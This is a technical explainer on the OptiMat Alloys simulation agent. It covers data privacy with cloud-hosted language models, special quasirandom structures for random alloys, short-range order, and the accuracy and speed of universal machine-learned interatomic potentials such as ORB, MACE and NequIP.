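In the recommended set-up, the chat page, simulation tools, potentials and database are on the user's computer, but the language model runs on a server belonging to Ollama. The agent therefore needs an internet connection and can't take new questions once the daily allowance has run out. The German release on idw describes the whole program as running on the user's computer, which isn't true of this set-up.

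This matters most for confidential alloys. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to send it the whole conversation each time, along with the system prompt and the tool descriptions. That text includes the alloy's composition and crystal type, anything the user has written about its purpose, and the results the tools return, such as density and stiffness. The atomic coordinates stay in the local database, but they are of little value to a competitor, who could generate a similar block of atoms from the composition. The composition is usually the secret, and the user can't request a calculation without naming the metals and their proportions.

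With OpenRouter, the text passes through two companies, OpenRouter and the provider that runs the chosen model. Whether they store it or use it for training depends on their terms, which may differ between free and paid models. A company with an unpatented alloy, or a university group bound by a confidentiality agreement with an industrial partner, would need to check those terms before using the agent. For them, a local model is the safer choice even if it calls tools a little less reliably. Hu and Turlo describe local operation as a step towards fully offline, privacy-preserving research.

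Another advantage of a local model is that it stays the same until the user replaces it. Hu and Turlo warn that providers may change or withdraw their models without notice, after which the agent may handle the same request differently. The numbers should hardly change, but the choice of steps and the explanation could.

Institutions that can't put an 80-gigabyte card in every office could also run the model on a shared server. C&CZ (2026), the computing service of the science faculty at Radboud University in the Netherlands, installed a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and two high-end graphics cards at the start of the year. It runs open models through Ollama, and the data never leave the university's network. The service was experimental at first, with models that C&CZ described as a few generations old, and it has no connection with OptiMat Alloys. But the Empa agent already works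 with Ollama, so a laboratory with a similar server could probably connect the agent to it easily. Each researcher's graphics card would then be free for the simulations, and the shared server could run a model as large as GPT-OSS-120B.

Hu and Turlo are developing a cloud database to pool results from different users. In later versions, a laboratory with secret compositions will need a reliable way to keep its entries out of this database, even if it runs the language model in-house.

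## Modelling a random mixture of metals with a small block of atoms

The agent's first simulation tool has to turn a composition and a crystal type into a list of atoms with positions. This is easy for a pure metal. Copying a single copper atom at regular intervals in three directions produces the whole crystal, so simulation programs calculate one small cell and assume that identical copies surround it. A random alloy also has regular sites, but the metals on them follow no repeating sequence, so no cell reproduces it exactly. *On generating Special Quasirandom Structures* (2026) notes that the need for repetition contradicts the nature of a disordered alloy.

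The Darmstadt grid avoided the problem by using an averaged medium, which keeps every atom on its ideal site. In a real alloy, large atoms push their neighbours aside, which lowers the energy, sometimes by a lot. In *Special Quasirandom Structures* (1990), Zunger, Wei and colleagues calculated that mixing two semiconductors, gallium antimonide and gallium arsenide, raises the energy by 237 meV per four atoms if the atoms are fixed in place and by 115 meV if they can move.

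The obvious alternative is to fill a block of sites at random. But a small block usually doesn't have typical neighbours, just as ten coin tosses usually don't give exactly five heads. Zunger and colleagues measured the deviation for an equal mixture of two elements. They gave one element the value +1 and the other −1, multiplied the values for every pair of nearest neighbours, and averaged the products. In an infinite random mixture the average is zero. In randomly filled blocks of 8 atoms it was typically off by 0.215, and with 125 atoms it was still off by 0.037. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of atoms, so halving it takes a block four times as large. At the time, DFT could handle about 50 atoms.

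They solved this by choosing the arrangement deliberately. They found an 8-atom cell in which the average is exactly zero for both first and second neighbours. The cell is an ordered stack of layers (two of one element, three of the other, two of the first, one of the second), but its atoms have the right mix of neighbours at short range, and near neighbours usually contribute most to the energy. The repetition causes errors only further out, where they matter less. In a test on aluminium gallium arsenide, the layered cell gave electronic energy gaps within 0.015 electronvolts of those from a randomly filled block of 2,304 atoms. Zunger and colleagues called such a cell a special quasirandom structure (SQS). They had demonstrated it only for semiconductors, but expected it to work for metals too.

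### Scoring an arrangement

OptiMat Alloys builds its blocks in the same way. For each arrangement, the program calculates

Φ = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *w<sub>s</sub>* [Π<sub>actual</sub>(*s*) − Π<sub>random</sub>(*s*)]²

where *s* is a shell of neighbours, Π is the pair correlation in that shell and *w<sub>s</sub>* is a weight. Hu and Turlo give the first shell a weight of 1.0 and the second 0.5. The lower the score, the closer the block is to a random mixture.

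With more than two metals, a single +1 or −1 is not enough, and the program has to check every combination of metals. Hu and Turlo cite the software library sqsgenerator for this step. Its documentation, *under the hood*, describes a measure called the Warren–Cowley parameter. For metals *i* and *j* it is α<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 − *P<sub>ij</sub>*/*c<sub>j</sub>*, where *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the fraction of an *i* atom's neighbours that are *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the share of *j* in the whole alloy. It is zero in a random mixture, negative if the two metals are neighbours more often than by chance, and positive if less often. In a random mixture of equal parts CoCrFeNi, a chromium atom's twelve nearest neighbours include on average three atoms of each metal.

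The program looks for a low score with a Monte Carlo search, which tries random changes. Each change typically swaps two atoms of different metals, so the composition stays the same. The program recalculates Φ and keeps the best arrangement it has found. It cannot try every arrangement, because there are too many. The 54 atoms in Hu and Turlo's tungsten-rich alloy, for example, can be distributed in about 4 × 10<sup>34</sup> ways. Each search therefore ends in a different arrangement.

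Hu and Turlo give two figures for the length of the search, one million and ten million steps. Both may be right if they raised the setting for their published calculations. Alloys with many metals need a longer search because they have more pair conditions to satisfy and fewer atoms of each metal to satisfy them with. The number of independent conditions in each shell rises from six with four metals to fifteen with six.

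Even a perfect score covers only pairs of atoms in the first two shells. *Multicomponent multisublattice alloys, nonconfigurational entropy and other additions* (2009), which describes a widely used alternative program, recommends matching larger groups of atoms as well. Hu and Turlo's formula also gives no weight to the third shell, which in FCC has 24 atoms, more than the first two together. The omission is a minor problem for the default block of 500 atoms, which would be fairly close to random in the outer shells even without a search, but it is more of a concern for a block of 48.

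### From a composition to a block

The tool starts from the standard cell of the crystal type, which has four atoms in FCC and two in BCC or HCP, and chooses how many times to repeat it in each direction. Repeating the BCC cell three times in each direction gives 54 atoms. Twelve FCC cells give 48 atoms, and the tool could arrange them as 1 × 3 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 3. The second is better because it is closer to a cube.

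Next, the percentages have to become whole atoms. For the tungsten-rich alloy, the target was the composition of the experimental thin film:

| Metal | Target (%) | Exact share of 54 atoms | Atoms used | Result (%) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 7.6 | 4.10 | 4 | 7.41 | −0.19 |
| Chromium | 19.3 | 10.42 | 10 | 18.52 | −0.78 |
| Iron | 8.4 | 4.54 | 5 | 9.26 | +0.86 |
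| Molybdenum | 20.7 | 11.18 | 11 | 20.37 | −0.33 |
| Nickel | 9.1 | 4.91 | 5 | 9.26 | +0.16 |
| Tungsten | 34.9 | 18.85 | 19 | 35.19 | +0.29 |

The errors in composition are all below one percentage point, although the block has a tenth more iron than it should. This hardly matters for properties such as density or stiffness.

Rounding to whole atoms can matter when the user compares two crystal types. Hu and Turlo compare this 54-atom BCC block with a 48-atom FCC block by their Gibbs free energy. Rounding to the nearest whole atom would give the FCC block 4 cobalt, 9 chromium, 4 iron, 10 molybdenum, 4 nickel and 17 tungsten atoms, so the two blocks would differ by about 0.9 percentage points each in cobalt, iron and nickel. Tungsten binds each atom more than four electronvolts more tightly than nickel does, so replacing one percentage point of nickel with tungsten changes the raw energy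 by more than 40 meV per atom. That is more than the energy difference between many competing crystal structures. Formation energies largely avoid this problem if the program subtracts the energies of the pure metals in the proportions it simulated. The article does not say whether Hu and Turlo corrected for the difference in composition.

The program sets the block's starting size using the weighted average of the pure metals' spacings, a rule of thumb known as Vegard's law: *a* = Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>*. For three parts copper and one part nickel, this gives 0.75 × 3.61 + 0.25 × 3.52 = 3.59 ångströms. An FCC alloy may contain metals that are not FCC when pure, such as chromium, so Hu and Turlo calculated reference spacings for the elements in all five crystal types, separately for each potential.

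### 48, 500 or 2,048 atoms

The three block sizes differ in how finely the user can set the composition and how far each atom is from its own copies. The distances below are for FCC CoCrFeNi, with the block as close to a cube as possible:

| Atoms | FCC cells | Smallest change in composition (percentage points) | Distance to the nearest copy (ångströms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 × 2 × 3 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
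| 500 | 5 × 5 × 5 | 0.2 | 17.7 |
| 2,048 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.05 | 28.3 |

Small blocks are much faster to simulate. Hu and Turlo generated and relaxed fifteen 54-atom blocks in about two minutes, or eight seconds each, whereas a single 500-atom block took several minutes. They also found that the average properties of CoCrFeNi hardly changed between 48 and 500 atoms, although the formation energy varied more among small blocks (by 2 to 4 meV per atom) than among larger ones (by at most about 1 meV per atom). They conclude that 48 atoms are enough for reliable bulk thermodynamic properties, provided the potential is accurate.

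CoCrFeNi is an easy case for a small block, though, since 48 atoms divide into twelve of each metal. 48 atoms can't be split equally among five metals, but 500 can. Minor ingredients are harder still to include. One of the magnetic alloys from the guided search at Darmstadt contains 0.2% titanium, which is one atom in 500 but rounds to none in 48. Uneven proportions also make it harder to imitate randomness. *Thermodynamic properties of binary HCP solution phases from special quasirandom structures* (2007) reports 16-atom HCP cells that matched a random alloy out to the fifth neighbours when the two metals were mixed equally, but only to the third when they were mixed three to one.

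Averaging many small blocks reduces the scatter, but every block has the same rounding error and the same nearby copies. It is sensible to use 48 atoms to explore and 500 for any result the user means to rely on. The case for 2,048 atoms is weaker. Hu and Turlo say they ran CoCrFeNi at this size too, but their table of results has only the two smaller sizes, and NequIP runs out of memory well below this size.

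### Real alloys are not fully random

A more basic objection is that the program models a random mixture, and a real alloy may not be one. Atoms in a real alloy attract some neighbours and repel others. If they can move about while the metal is hot, they settle into arrangements with more of the pairs that attract, although the crystal may still look disordered over long distances. The Darmstadt grid also leaves out this short-range order.

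Calculations suggest that short-range ordering can be strong. Nitol, Tamm and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving DFT accuracy in short range ordering and stacking fault energy*, list Warren–Cowley parameters for CoCrFeNi at 500 kelvin from earlier DFT simulations. The chromium–chromium value is 0.59, so a chromium atom has about 1.2 chromium neighbours on average, compared with three in a random mixture. In CoCrNi, the DFT value is 0.42, which gives 2.3 chromium neighbours instead of four. Chromium's preferred neighbours include nickel and cobalt.

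Nitol and colleagues also trained a machine-learned potential on these alloys and concluded that it underestimates the order. But the order parameters for one metal, weighted by composition, must add up to zero, and those in their table for the potential don't. The table gives only 0.26 for chromium next to chromium in CoCrFeNi, while the potential's values for chromium next to the other three metals imply about 0.7, slightly more order than in DFT. The table probably puts pairs of the same metal on a different scale.

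Experiments have taken longer to settle the matter. Chromium, cobalt and nickel have 24, 27 and 28 electrons, so they scatter X-rays and electron beams almost equally and are hard to tell apart. Several groups took faint extra spots in electron diffraction patterns as signs of order, but later work showed that other effects, including lattice vibrations and crystal defects, can produce similar spots. Neutrons give much better contrast because nickel scatters them about three times as strongly as chromium and four times as strongly as cobalt.

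Bacurau, Salvador and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Observation of Chemical Short-Range Order in CoCrNi Alloy Using Neutron Diffraction*, used this contrast to compare a CoCrNi powder that had solidified extremely fast from a spray of molten droplets with powders held for between 24 and 240 hours at 748 or 798 kelvin, hot enough for atoms to rearrange. All of them showed a broad, weak peak at the position expected for short-range order, and atomic simulations reproduced it. The peak's area in the rapidly solidified powder was already about 70% of its area after the longest treatment.

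That percentage compares the samples with each other and doesn't measure how many neighbours differ from a random mixture. It also depends on where one draws the background under a weak peak. It is still good evidence that ordinary fast cooling does not produce random CoCrNi. A second neutron measurement by Bacurau and colleagues pointed to nickel-rich discs about 22 ångströms across, which would not fit into a 500-atom block. But they set up the instrument for structures larger than about 100 ångströms, so the size needs confirmation.

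Heat weakens the order. Chen, Rignanese and Hautier (2026), in *Short-range order in the CoCrFeMnNi high-entropy alloy from cluster expansion*, studied this in the best-known five-metal alloy. A cluster expansion is a formula that calculates the energy of an arrangement by adding up contributions from small groups of atoms, in this case pairs and triplets. Chen and colleagues fitted it to about 3,200 DFT calculations, then simulated 13,500 atoms as they cooled from 1,800 kelvin. The main ordering set in at about 1,430 kelvin, again because chromium atoms avoid each other. Well above that temperature, the entropy was close to that of a random mixture. Chen and colleagues warn against taking the ordering temperature literally, since the simulation leaves out vibrations and magnetism. It may well be too high, because experimenters have obtained the alloy as a single disordered phase after annealing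 at 1,273 kelvin.

An SQS block therefore represents an alloy at high temperature, or one that kept its high-temperature arrangement on cooling. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) distinguishes the two methods in the same way. A cluster expansion samples many arrangements to find which ones the alloy tends to form, whereas an SQS uses correlations only to build a representative random structure.

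### How much the order changes the stiffness

According to Hu and Turlo, short-range order can shift elastic constants by 5 to 15%. They cite Nitol and colleagues, who used their potential to calculate the stiffness of both random and ordered blocks. A cubic crystal has three elastic constants. *C*<sub>11</sub> measures resistance to stretching along a cube edge, *C*<sub>12</sub> the sideways stress that this stretching causes, and *C*<sub>44</sub> resistance to one kind of shear. The values are in gigapascals:

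| Quantity | CoCrFeNi, random | CoCrFeNi, ordered | Change | CoCrNi, random | CoCrNi, ordered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C*<sub>11</sub> | 214 | 246 | +15% | 247 | 266 | +8% |
| *C*<sub>12</sub> | 138 | 139 | +1% | 149 | 145 | −3% |
| *C*<sub>44</sub> | 136 | 149 | +10% | 145 | 155 | +7% |
| Bulk modulus | 164 | 175 | +7% | 182 | 186 | +2% |

The 5 to 15% range is about right for CoCrFeNi, except for *C*<sub>12</sub>, and somewhat high for CoCrNi. But users are more likely to look at the shear modulus and Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) of ordinary metal with many crystal grains, and these change more. They depend on the difference between *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>12</sub>, which rises by 41% in CoCrFeNi. With the averaging formulas that OptiMat Alloys uses, the shear modulus rises by about 21% and Young's modulus by about 19%.

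These figures are probably near the upper end for a real sample. Nitol and colleagues ordered their blocks at 300 kelvin, where a simulation can swap atoms freely but atoms in real metal hardly move. Another potential, trained only on CoCrNi, gives increases of just 2 to 4% for that alloy. Comparisons with measurements are inconclusive, because the ordered block is closer to the measured stiffness overall for CoCrFeNi, but the random block is closer on all three elastic constants for CoCrNi.

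### Adding order to the simulation

Hu and Turlo plan to include short-range order in a later version by combining Monte Carlo with molecular dynamics. Molecular dynamics moves the atoms step by step according to the forces on them. From time to time, the program also proposes swapping two atoms of different metals. It accepts the swap if the energy falls. If the energy rises by Δ*E*, it accepts the swap with probability exp(−Δ*E*/*kT*), so it accepts more of these unfavourable swaps at high temperature. The SQS search also swaps atoms, but it chooses which swaps to keep by how closely the block resembles a random mixture, not by energy.

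Bacurau and colleagues used 60,000 trial swaps for 4,000 atoms. At the same number of swaps per atom, a default block would need 7,500. A relaxation in OptiMat Alloys takes up to 1,000 steps and a few minutes, so ordering the atoms in a block might take half an hour to an hour, which looks manageable.

Accuracy is the greater difficulty, because the result depends on small energy differences between one set of neighbours and another, which a potential can get wrong even when it predicts the atomic spacing well. In Nitol and colleagues' comparison, an older type of potential predicted that nickel and chromium repel each other in CoCrNi, whereas DFT predicts that they attract. Hu and Turlo would need to test their general-purpose potentials for this error before relying on them. The user would also have to supply a temperature that reflects how the metal was made, since the atoms in a slowly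 cooled casting are ordered differently from those in a quenched sheet of the same alloy.

Until then, the random model is adequate for atomic spacing and density. Nitol and colleagues found that ordering changes the spacing by 0.3% at most. The model also works for comparing alloys that differ widely. The tungsten-rich alloy's bulk modulus is 48% above that of CoCrFeNi, so a 7% shift from ordering would not change which is higher. The model is poor for ranking two alloys whose stiffness differs by a tenth, or for choosing between crystal structures that are close in energy. It also doesn't suit an alloy that has been held at moderate heat long enough for order to develop.

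These limits come from a few closely related alloys, all containing chromium, cobalt and nickel. The same percentages may not apply to a mixture of tungsten, molybdenum and other metals.

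## How machine-learned potentials supply energies and forces

After arranging the atoms, the tool has to work out which way each one should move. Relaxing one block takes up to 1,000 calculations of its energy and forces, and the stiffness and thermal tools need many more. A machine-learned potential does all these calculations. OptiMat Alloys offers eight potentials from the ORB, MACE and NequIP families. They are called "universal" because each covers most of the periodic table. A traditional potential covers only the metals it was fitted for, and Hu and Turlo note that hardly any exist for combinations of four or five metals.

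### From positions to energies

The three families share the same basic steps:

1. The program turns the block into a graph, a network of points and links. Each atom is a point, and a link joins any two atoms closer than a cutoff distance, typically about 6 ångströms. In CoCrFeNi, every atom then has 78 neighbours, so a block of 500 atoms has 19,500 links. Atoms near one face of the block link to copies of the atoms near the opposite face.
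2. Each atom receives a list of numbers that at first depends only on its element.
3. For every link, the neural network computes a "message" in each direction from the lists of numbers and the length and direction of the link. It adds up the messages that arrive at each atom and uses the sum to update that atom's list. A chromium atom's list now describes chromium with these particular neighbours at these distances.
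4. The network repeats the third step. With a cutoff of 6 ångströms, two rounds bring in the influence of atoms up to 12 ångströms away.
5. A final part of the network converts each atom's list into an energy *E<sub>i</sub>*, and the energy of the block is the sum, *E* = Σ *E<sub>i</sub>*.

Because each atom has a limited number of neighbours, doubling the number of atoms takes about twice as much computation with a machine-learned potential, compared with about eight times as much in conventional DFT.

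The force on atom *i* is **F**<sub>*i*</sub> = −∂*E*/∂**r**<sub>*i*</sub>, the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves. The network is a differentiable formula, so the computer can calculate this derivative exactly. A similar derivative with respect to the size of the block gives the stress, which determines whether the program expands or shrinks the block.

Some potentials skip the derivative and predict the forces directly. In *Orb-v3* (2025), Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues report 125 evaluations per second for a direct version of ORB and 28 for the matching version that uses derivatives, both for 1,000 atoms on an Nvidia H200 data-centre card. But directly predicted forces need not agree with the energy. An atom could then gain energy by travelling round a closed loop, which spoils long simulations of atomic motion. Potentials that use the derivative are called conservative,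 and Hu and Turlo used the conservative version of ORB for their tests on CoCrFeNi.

Training adjusts the network's parameters until its energies, forces and stresses match a large set of DFT results. Most of the information is in the forces, because a DFT calculation on 100 atoms gives one energy but 300 force components.

### ORB, MACE and NequIP

The potentials differ in design mainly in how they handle rotation. When a block of atoms rotates, its energy must stay the same and the forces must rotate with it. MACE and NequIP guarantee this mathematically because their lists contain directional quantities that rotate with the atoms. NequIP builds each message from one neighbour at a time, while MACE combines several neighbours, so its messages depend directly on the angles between them.

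ORB, from the company Orbital Materials, does not guarantee that a structure's energy stays the same when the structure is rotated. It learns this approximately from its training, which penalises energies that change. Rhodes and colleagues found that this penalty made the energy about five times more consistent, and they argue that a strict guarantee is unnecessary with enough good data.

Most of the training data come from OMat24, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations. About half are snapshots of simulated atomic motion, and the rest are structures with randomly displaced atoms. Two smaller sets are MPtrj, with 1.58 million steps from relaxations in the Materials Project database, and sAlex, a selection from the Alexandria database. Rhodes and colleagues trained the OMat24 versions of ORB only on the snapshots of motion, because the displaced structures made its predictions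 worse for pairs of unlike atoms.

| | ORB v3 | MACE-OMAT-0 | NequIP-OAM-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour under rotation | Learned | Built in | Built in |
| Training data | OMat24 in the version its developers recommend | OMat24 | OMat24, sAlex and MPtrj |
| Elements accepted | 117 | 89 | 86 |
| Largest block that ran on a 16-gigabyte card | 2,916 atoms (conservative), 4,000 (direct) | 4,000 atoms | 500 atoms |
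| Role in OptiMat Alloys | Default | Atomic vibrations | Highest accuracy |

ORB accepts 117 elements, but many of them were probably not in its training data, since MACE was trained on the same collection and covers 89. This matters little for alloys, because most of the extra elements are too radioactive to use. Memory is a bigger constraint, because it rules out NequIP for the largest blocks. NequIP also runs as a separate program, which slows its relaxations.

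### Hu and Turlo's accuracy tests

Hu and Turlo tested three potentials on pure elements, alloys and measured properties. The ranges below run from the best potential to the worst.

For the elements, Hu and Turlo made about 180 comparisons between the potentials and OQMD, a public database of DFT results. The potentials and DFT agreed on the most stable crystal type for 79 to 89% of the elements. The average error in atomic spacing was 0.09 to 0.12 ångströms, or about 3% for a typical metal. A few bad cases probably account for much of this error. The 180 comparisons must include crystal types that some elements do not normally adopt, and Hu and Turlo mention that MACE gave large deviations for elements in the diamond structure.

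The alloy test is more relevant and gave better results. For 28 mixtures of two or more metals, the average error against Hu and Turlo's own DFT calculations was at most 0.011 ångströms in spacing and 14 meV per atom in formation energy. That energy error is small compared with the 119 meV by which disorder stabilises an equal mixture of four metals at 1,000 kelvin. But it can reverse which of two crystal types is predicted to be more stable when they are close in energy, although some of the error cancels if both have the same composition. The 28 alloys are also a tiny sample of the combinations users might request.

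The third test compared predictions for 20 pure metals with experimental values. The average error in the bulk modulus was 16 to 25 gigapascals, more than a tenth of copper's value of about 140. This error includes both the potential's error and DFT's own. Older potentials did no better even when compared with DFT instead of experiment. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a public comparison platform, gives errors of 33 gigapascals for FCC elements and 41 for HCP elements with the previous version of ORB. The corresponding errors for an early MACE model are 19 and 36.

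### Independent tests on metals

The largest independent test on metals supports a more cautious view. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) tested 14 potentials on about 1.45 million ordered structures, nearly all of them compounds of two or three metals. It compared the results with AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the potentials had been trained on. The average error in formation energy was 32.7 meV per atom for MACE-OMAT-0 and 35.8 for ORB v3. Across all 14 potentials, it ranged from 18.3 for eqV2 to 126.5 for CHGNet. NequIP-OAM-XL was not tested, but SevenNet-MF, which has a similar design, had an average error of 28.2.

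Some of this error comes from the DFT reference data. Hart and Pursley found that AFLOW and Alexandria, which use the same DFT approximation, differ by 5.8 meV per atom for a typical structure and by 16.4 on average, because a few structures disagree badly. After correcting for systematic offsets in the energy of each element, they estimated that the error was about 10 meV above this level for MACE and about 12 meV above it for ORB. DFT databases also differ on which structure is most stable. OQMD and Alexandria have the same most stable structure for 84% of the compositions that could be compared, so the 79 to 89% in Hu and Turlo's element test may partly reflect uncertainty in DFT.

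ORB's error depends strongly on relaxation. It fell from 35.8 to 20.2 meV, below MACE's 24.2 meV, when Hart and Pursley kept the atoms where AFLOW had put them. So nearly half of ORB's error came from ORB moving the atoms or reshaping the cell. OptiMat Alloys relaxes every block but keeps its shape fixed, which should prevent some of this drift.

Hart and Pursley also found that a potential can be badly wrong about a pure element. One version of MACE, MACE-MPA, gives iron in the diamond arrangement an energy 0.94 eV per atom below that of every sound iron structure. If a program used that value as iron's reference energy, the formation energy of an alloy with one quarter iron would be off by 235 meV per atom. OptiMat's stored references include the diamond arrangement for every element, so a potential with this defect could make its formation energies wrong. MACE-OMAT-0 appears not to have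 this problem for iron, since its formation energy for CoCrFeNi is within 10 meV of DFT.

High-entropy materials are harder for machine-learned potentials to model accurately. In *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials*, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested eleven potentials on 7,599 structures in which at least five elements mix, each making up 5 to 35% of the mixture. The potentials' average errors in formation energy were 41 to 67 meV per atom, three to five times the upper limit in Hu and Turlo's alloy test. Only 1,867 of the structures are metals, and the others contain elements such as oxygen or chlorine, so the errors for metals alone may differ.

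Part of the difficulty is that the training sets consist mainly of structures with three or four elements. In *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys*, Shuang, Ying and colleagues (2026) similarly found that potentials trained only on pure metals and two-metal alloys had larger energy errors on test structures outside that set. But more varied training data may not be enough. Du and colleagues found that OMat24 already covers much of the range of uneven local surroundings in their test, yet errors there remained high.

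Force errors were almost twice as large when two atoms were closer together than usual for their elements as when they were farther apart than usual by the same amount. This is a concern for alloys that combine large and small atoms, such as tungsten and nickel, because some pairs inevitably end up squeezed.

No family of models is the most accurate on every test. NequIP-OAM-XL had the lowest errors for shear and Young's modulus in Du and colleagues' comparison. For the bulk modulus, Rhodes and colleagues report an average error of 8 gigapascals for ORB and 13 for MACE-OMAT-0; for the shear modulus, both average 9. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025), which introduces a newer MACE model, also ranks ORB first for the bulk modulus, across 12,122 materials. Yet ORB is the least accurate of the three for the bulk modulus of CoCrFeNi, so a low average error over thousands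 of crystals does not guarantee accuracy for a particular alloy.

### The million-fold speed claim

Hu and Turlo report that the potentials are up to several million times faster than DFT. They timed single evaluations of CoCrFeNi blocks with the potentials and with VASP, a widely used DFT program, on the same 16-gigabyte workstation card. The article labels the potentials' times as milliseconds, but its own ratios fit only seconds:

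| Atoms | VASP | ORB (direct), as printed | Ratio if milliseconds | Ratio if seconds | Printed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.6 minutes | 0.10 | 7 million | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 108 | 79.5 minutes | 0.10 | 48 million | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| 256 | 3.78 days | 0.10 | 3.3 billion | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |

For 32 atoms, 11.6 minutes is 696 seconds, which divided by 0.10 gives about 7,000. Other figures confirm that the unit should be seconds. Generating and relaxing a 500-atom block takes three to seven minutes, with at most 1,000 relaxation steps. At 0.1 milliseconds each, those steps would take a tenth of a second in total. Rhodes and colleagues' rate of 28 evaluations per second is also about 36 milliseconds per evaluation, on a much more powerful card.

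So the ratios are arithmetically right, but the unit is wrong. Also, only the 256-atom row reaches a million, and Hu and Turlo estimated its VASP time instead of measuring it. VASP completed only one iteration of its search for the electron density, in 90.7 minutes, and they multiplied that by 60. An iteration for 108 atoms took about 80 seconds. If the time grew with the cube of the number of atoms, an iteration for 256 would take about 18 minutes, and the ratio would be about 635,000. The measured 90.7 minutes suggests that the card was short of memory, though the first iteration may also include some setup.

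The VASP runs also failed to converge within the 60-iteration limit. Hu and Turlo therefore call the VASP times lower bounds and the ratios upper bounds, but the ratios are also lower bounds, because a longer VASP time would make them larger. More importantly, an unconverged run has not produced a usable energy. A specialist would change the settings, and well-chosen settings might need fewer than 60 iterations.

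DFT is also at a disadvantage on workstation graphics cards because its programs rely on high-precision arithmetic, which these cards perform at a small fraction of their normal speed. Data-centre cards and clusters of ordinary processors are much better suited to this arithmetic.

The potentials may not have run at full speed either. Their times barely change between 32 and 500 atoms, and the direct and conservative versions of ORB take equally long, although Rhodes and colleagues found a more than fourfold difference between them. This suggests that most of the 0.1 seconds per call is fixed overhead. The computing time can be almost independent of the number of atoms, as Hu and Turlo conclude, only while this overhead accounts for most of it. ORB's direct version already takes twice as long with 4,000 atoms as with 32.

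A fair comparison would time a whole task, such as relaxing the same 108-atom block from the same starting point with both methods. The DFT run would have to converge, using a specialist's settings on suitable hardware, and could reuse the electron density from one step to the next. The comparison would also need to include the hardware cost and the difference between the two results.

Even if better settings and hardware made DFT a hundred times faster, ORB would still be almost 500 times faster for 108 atoms. The benefit to a user is clearer from Hu and Turlo's other estimate, that work that takes a few weeks on a supercomputer with DFT takes hours per alloy on a workstation with a machine-learned potential.

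### Potentials that are too soft

A potential is too soft if its energy rises too slowly when atoms leave their resting positions. The simulated metal is then too easy to deform and vibrates too slowly. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) found this problem in three early potentials, including the first universal MACE model. Their training data consisted mostly of atoms near their resting positions, so the networks had little information about how steeply the energy rises farther from those positions.

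Newer potentials have largely overcome this softening, at least on average. Hart and Pursley compared the potentials' shear moduli with DFT values for about 795 compounds. CHGNet typically gave 48% of the DFT value and M3GNet 71%, while ORB v3 and MACE-MPA were typically within 3%. Individual alloys can still come out too soft, as CoCrFeNi does with ORB.

In Hart and Pursley's comparison, the potentials agreed better with AFLOW once the compounds that AFLOW had calculated with a Hubbard correction were removed. This correction is an extra energy term for electrons that stay close to one atom. AFLOW had used it for 78% of the compounds with known stiffness, but the potentials had been trained mostly on calculations without it for such compounds, so the two sets of results were based on different physics. Removing these compounds also excluded every compound containing any of 28 particular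 metals.

The potentials also sometimes make large errors on structures containing heavy refractory metals, a group that includes tungsten and molybdenum. Hart and Pursley confirmed 643 structures where two DFT databases agreed with each other and the potentials were wrong by more than 300 meV per atom, and 68% of these contained a heavy refractory metal. Du and colleagues also list tungsten and molybdenum among the metals whose forces are hardest to predict. Confirmed errors this large are rare among the 1.4 million structures, but they affect the metals that engineers want for high-temperature alloys.

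### Magnetism without magnets

Iron, cobalt and nickel atoms act as small magnets, and chromium and manganese often do in alloys. The energy depends on which way these magnets point and how strong they are. ORB, MACE and NequIP take only elements and positions as input, so they give one energy for each arrangement of atoms, whatever its magnetic state. Magnetism affects their predictions indirectly, through the magnetic state that each DFT calculation in the training data converged to. An OptiMat user therefore cannot choose between aligned and randomly oriented magnets, a choice the Darmstadt group had for its grid.

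Ramakrishna, Lokamani and Cangi (2026), in *Can MACE Potentials Accurately Describe Magnetism and Phase Stability in Fe–Ni Alloys?*, tested MACE models, which lack magnetic input, on random mixtures of iron and nickel. At about 13 gigapascals, iron changes from BCC to HCP, and its magnetism weakens under compression. Experiments show that nickel lowers the pressure of this change, but every MACE model in the study predicted that nickel raises it. Even a model that the group had trained specially on iron–nickel blocks made this error, so better data could not make up for the missing magnetic input.

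Magnetism is a smaller problem at normal pressure. Hart and Pursley found that none of their potentials had a larger average error for magnetic compounds than for non-magnetic ones. This is reassuring for alloys in the same magnetic state as in the DFT training data, but less so for alloys whose magnetic moments become disordered on heating or that have several competing magnetic states.

A more fundamental remedy is to give the network the magnetic moments. *Equivariant Many-body Message Passing Interatomic Potentials for Magnetic Materials* (2026) describes mMACE, a version of MACE that does this. mMACE could distinguish the energies of different magnetic states of chromium nitride, which ordinary MACE could not. On a broad dataset, it was also more accurate than MACE for magnetic structures and about as accurate for the rest. The drawback for OptiMat Alloys would be that the program would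 have to find the right moments as well as the right atomic positions.

### Errors inherited from PBE

A potential that reproduced its training data perfectly would still have the errors of DFT. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact formula for the part of the energy that describes how electrons avoid each other. PBE, published in 1996, is a popular approximation to that part. It tends to make solids of the heavier metals slightly too large and too soft. All the potentials in OptiMat Alloys learned from PBE calculations, so they can share these errors, and agreement between them doesn't rule the errors out.

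Hu and Turlo describe the data for metallic alloys as plain PBE, without Hubbard corrections, while Ramakrishna and colleagues label OMat24 as PBE with them. Both can be right, since such datasets typically apply the correction to certain oxides and fluorides but not to metals. However, one network is then trained on both kinds of calculation, and Ramakrishna and colleagues warn that inconsistent use of the correction can make the energies incompatible. In their tests, the MACE model trained on OMat24 gave volumes that were too small for BCC iron–nickel alloys under pressure.

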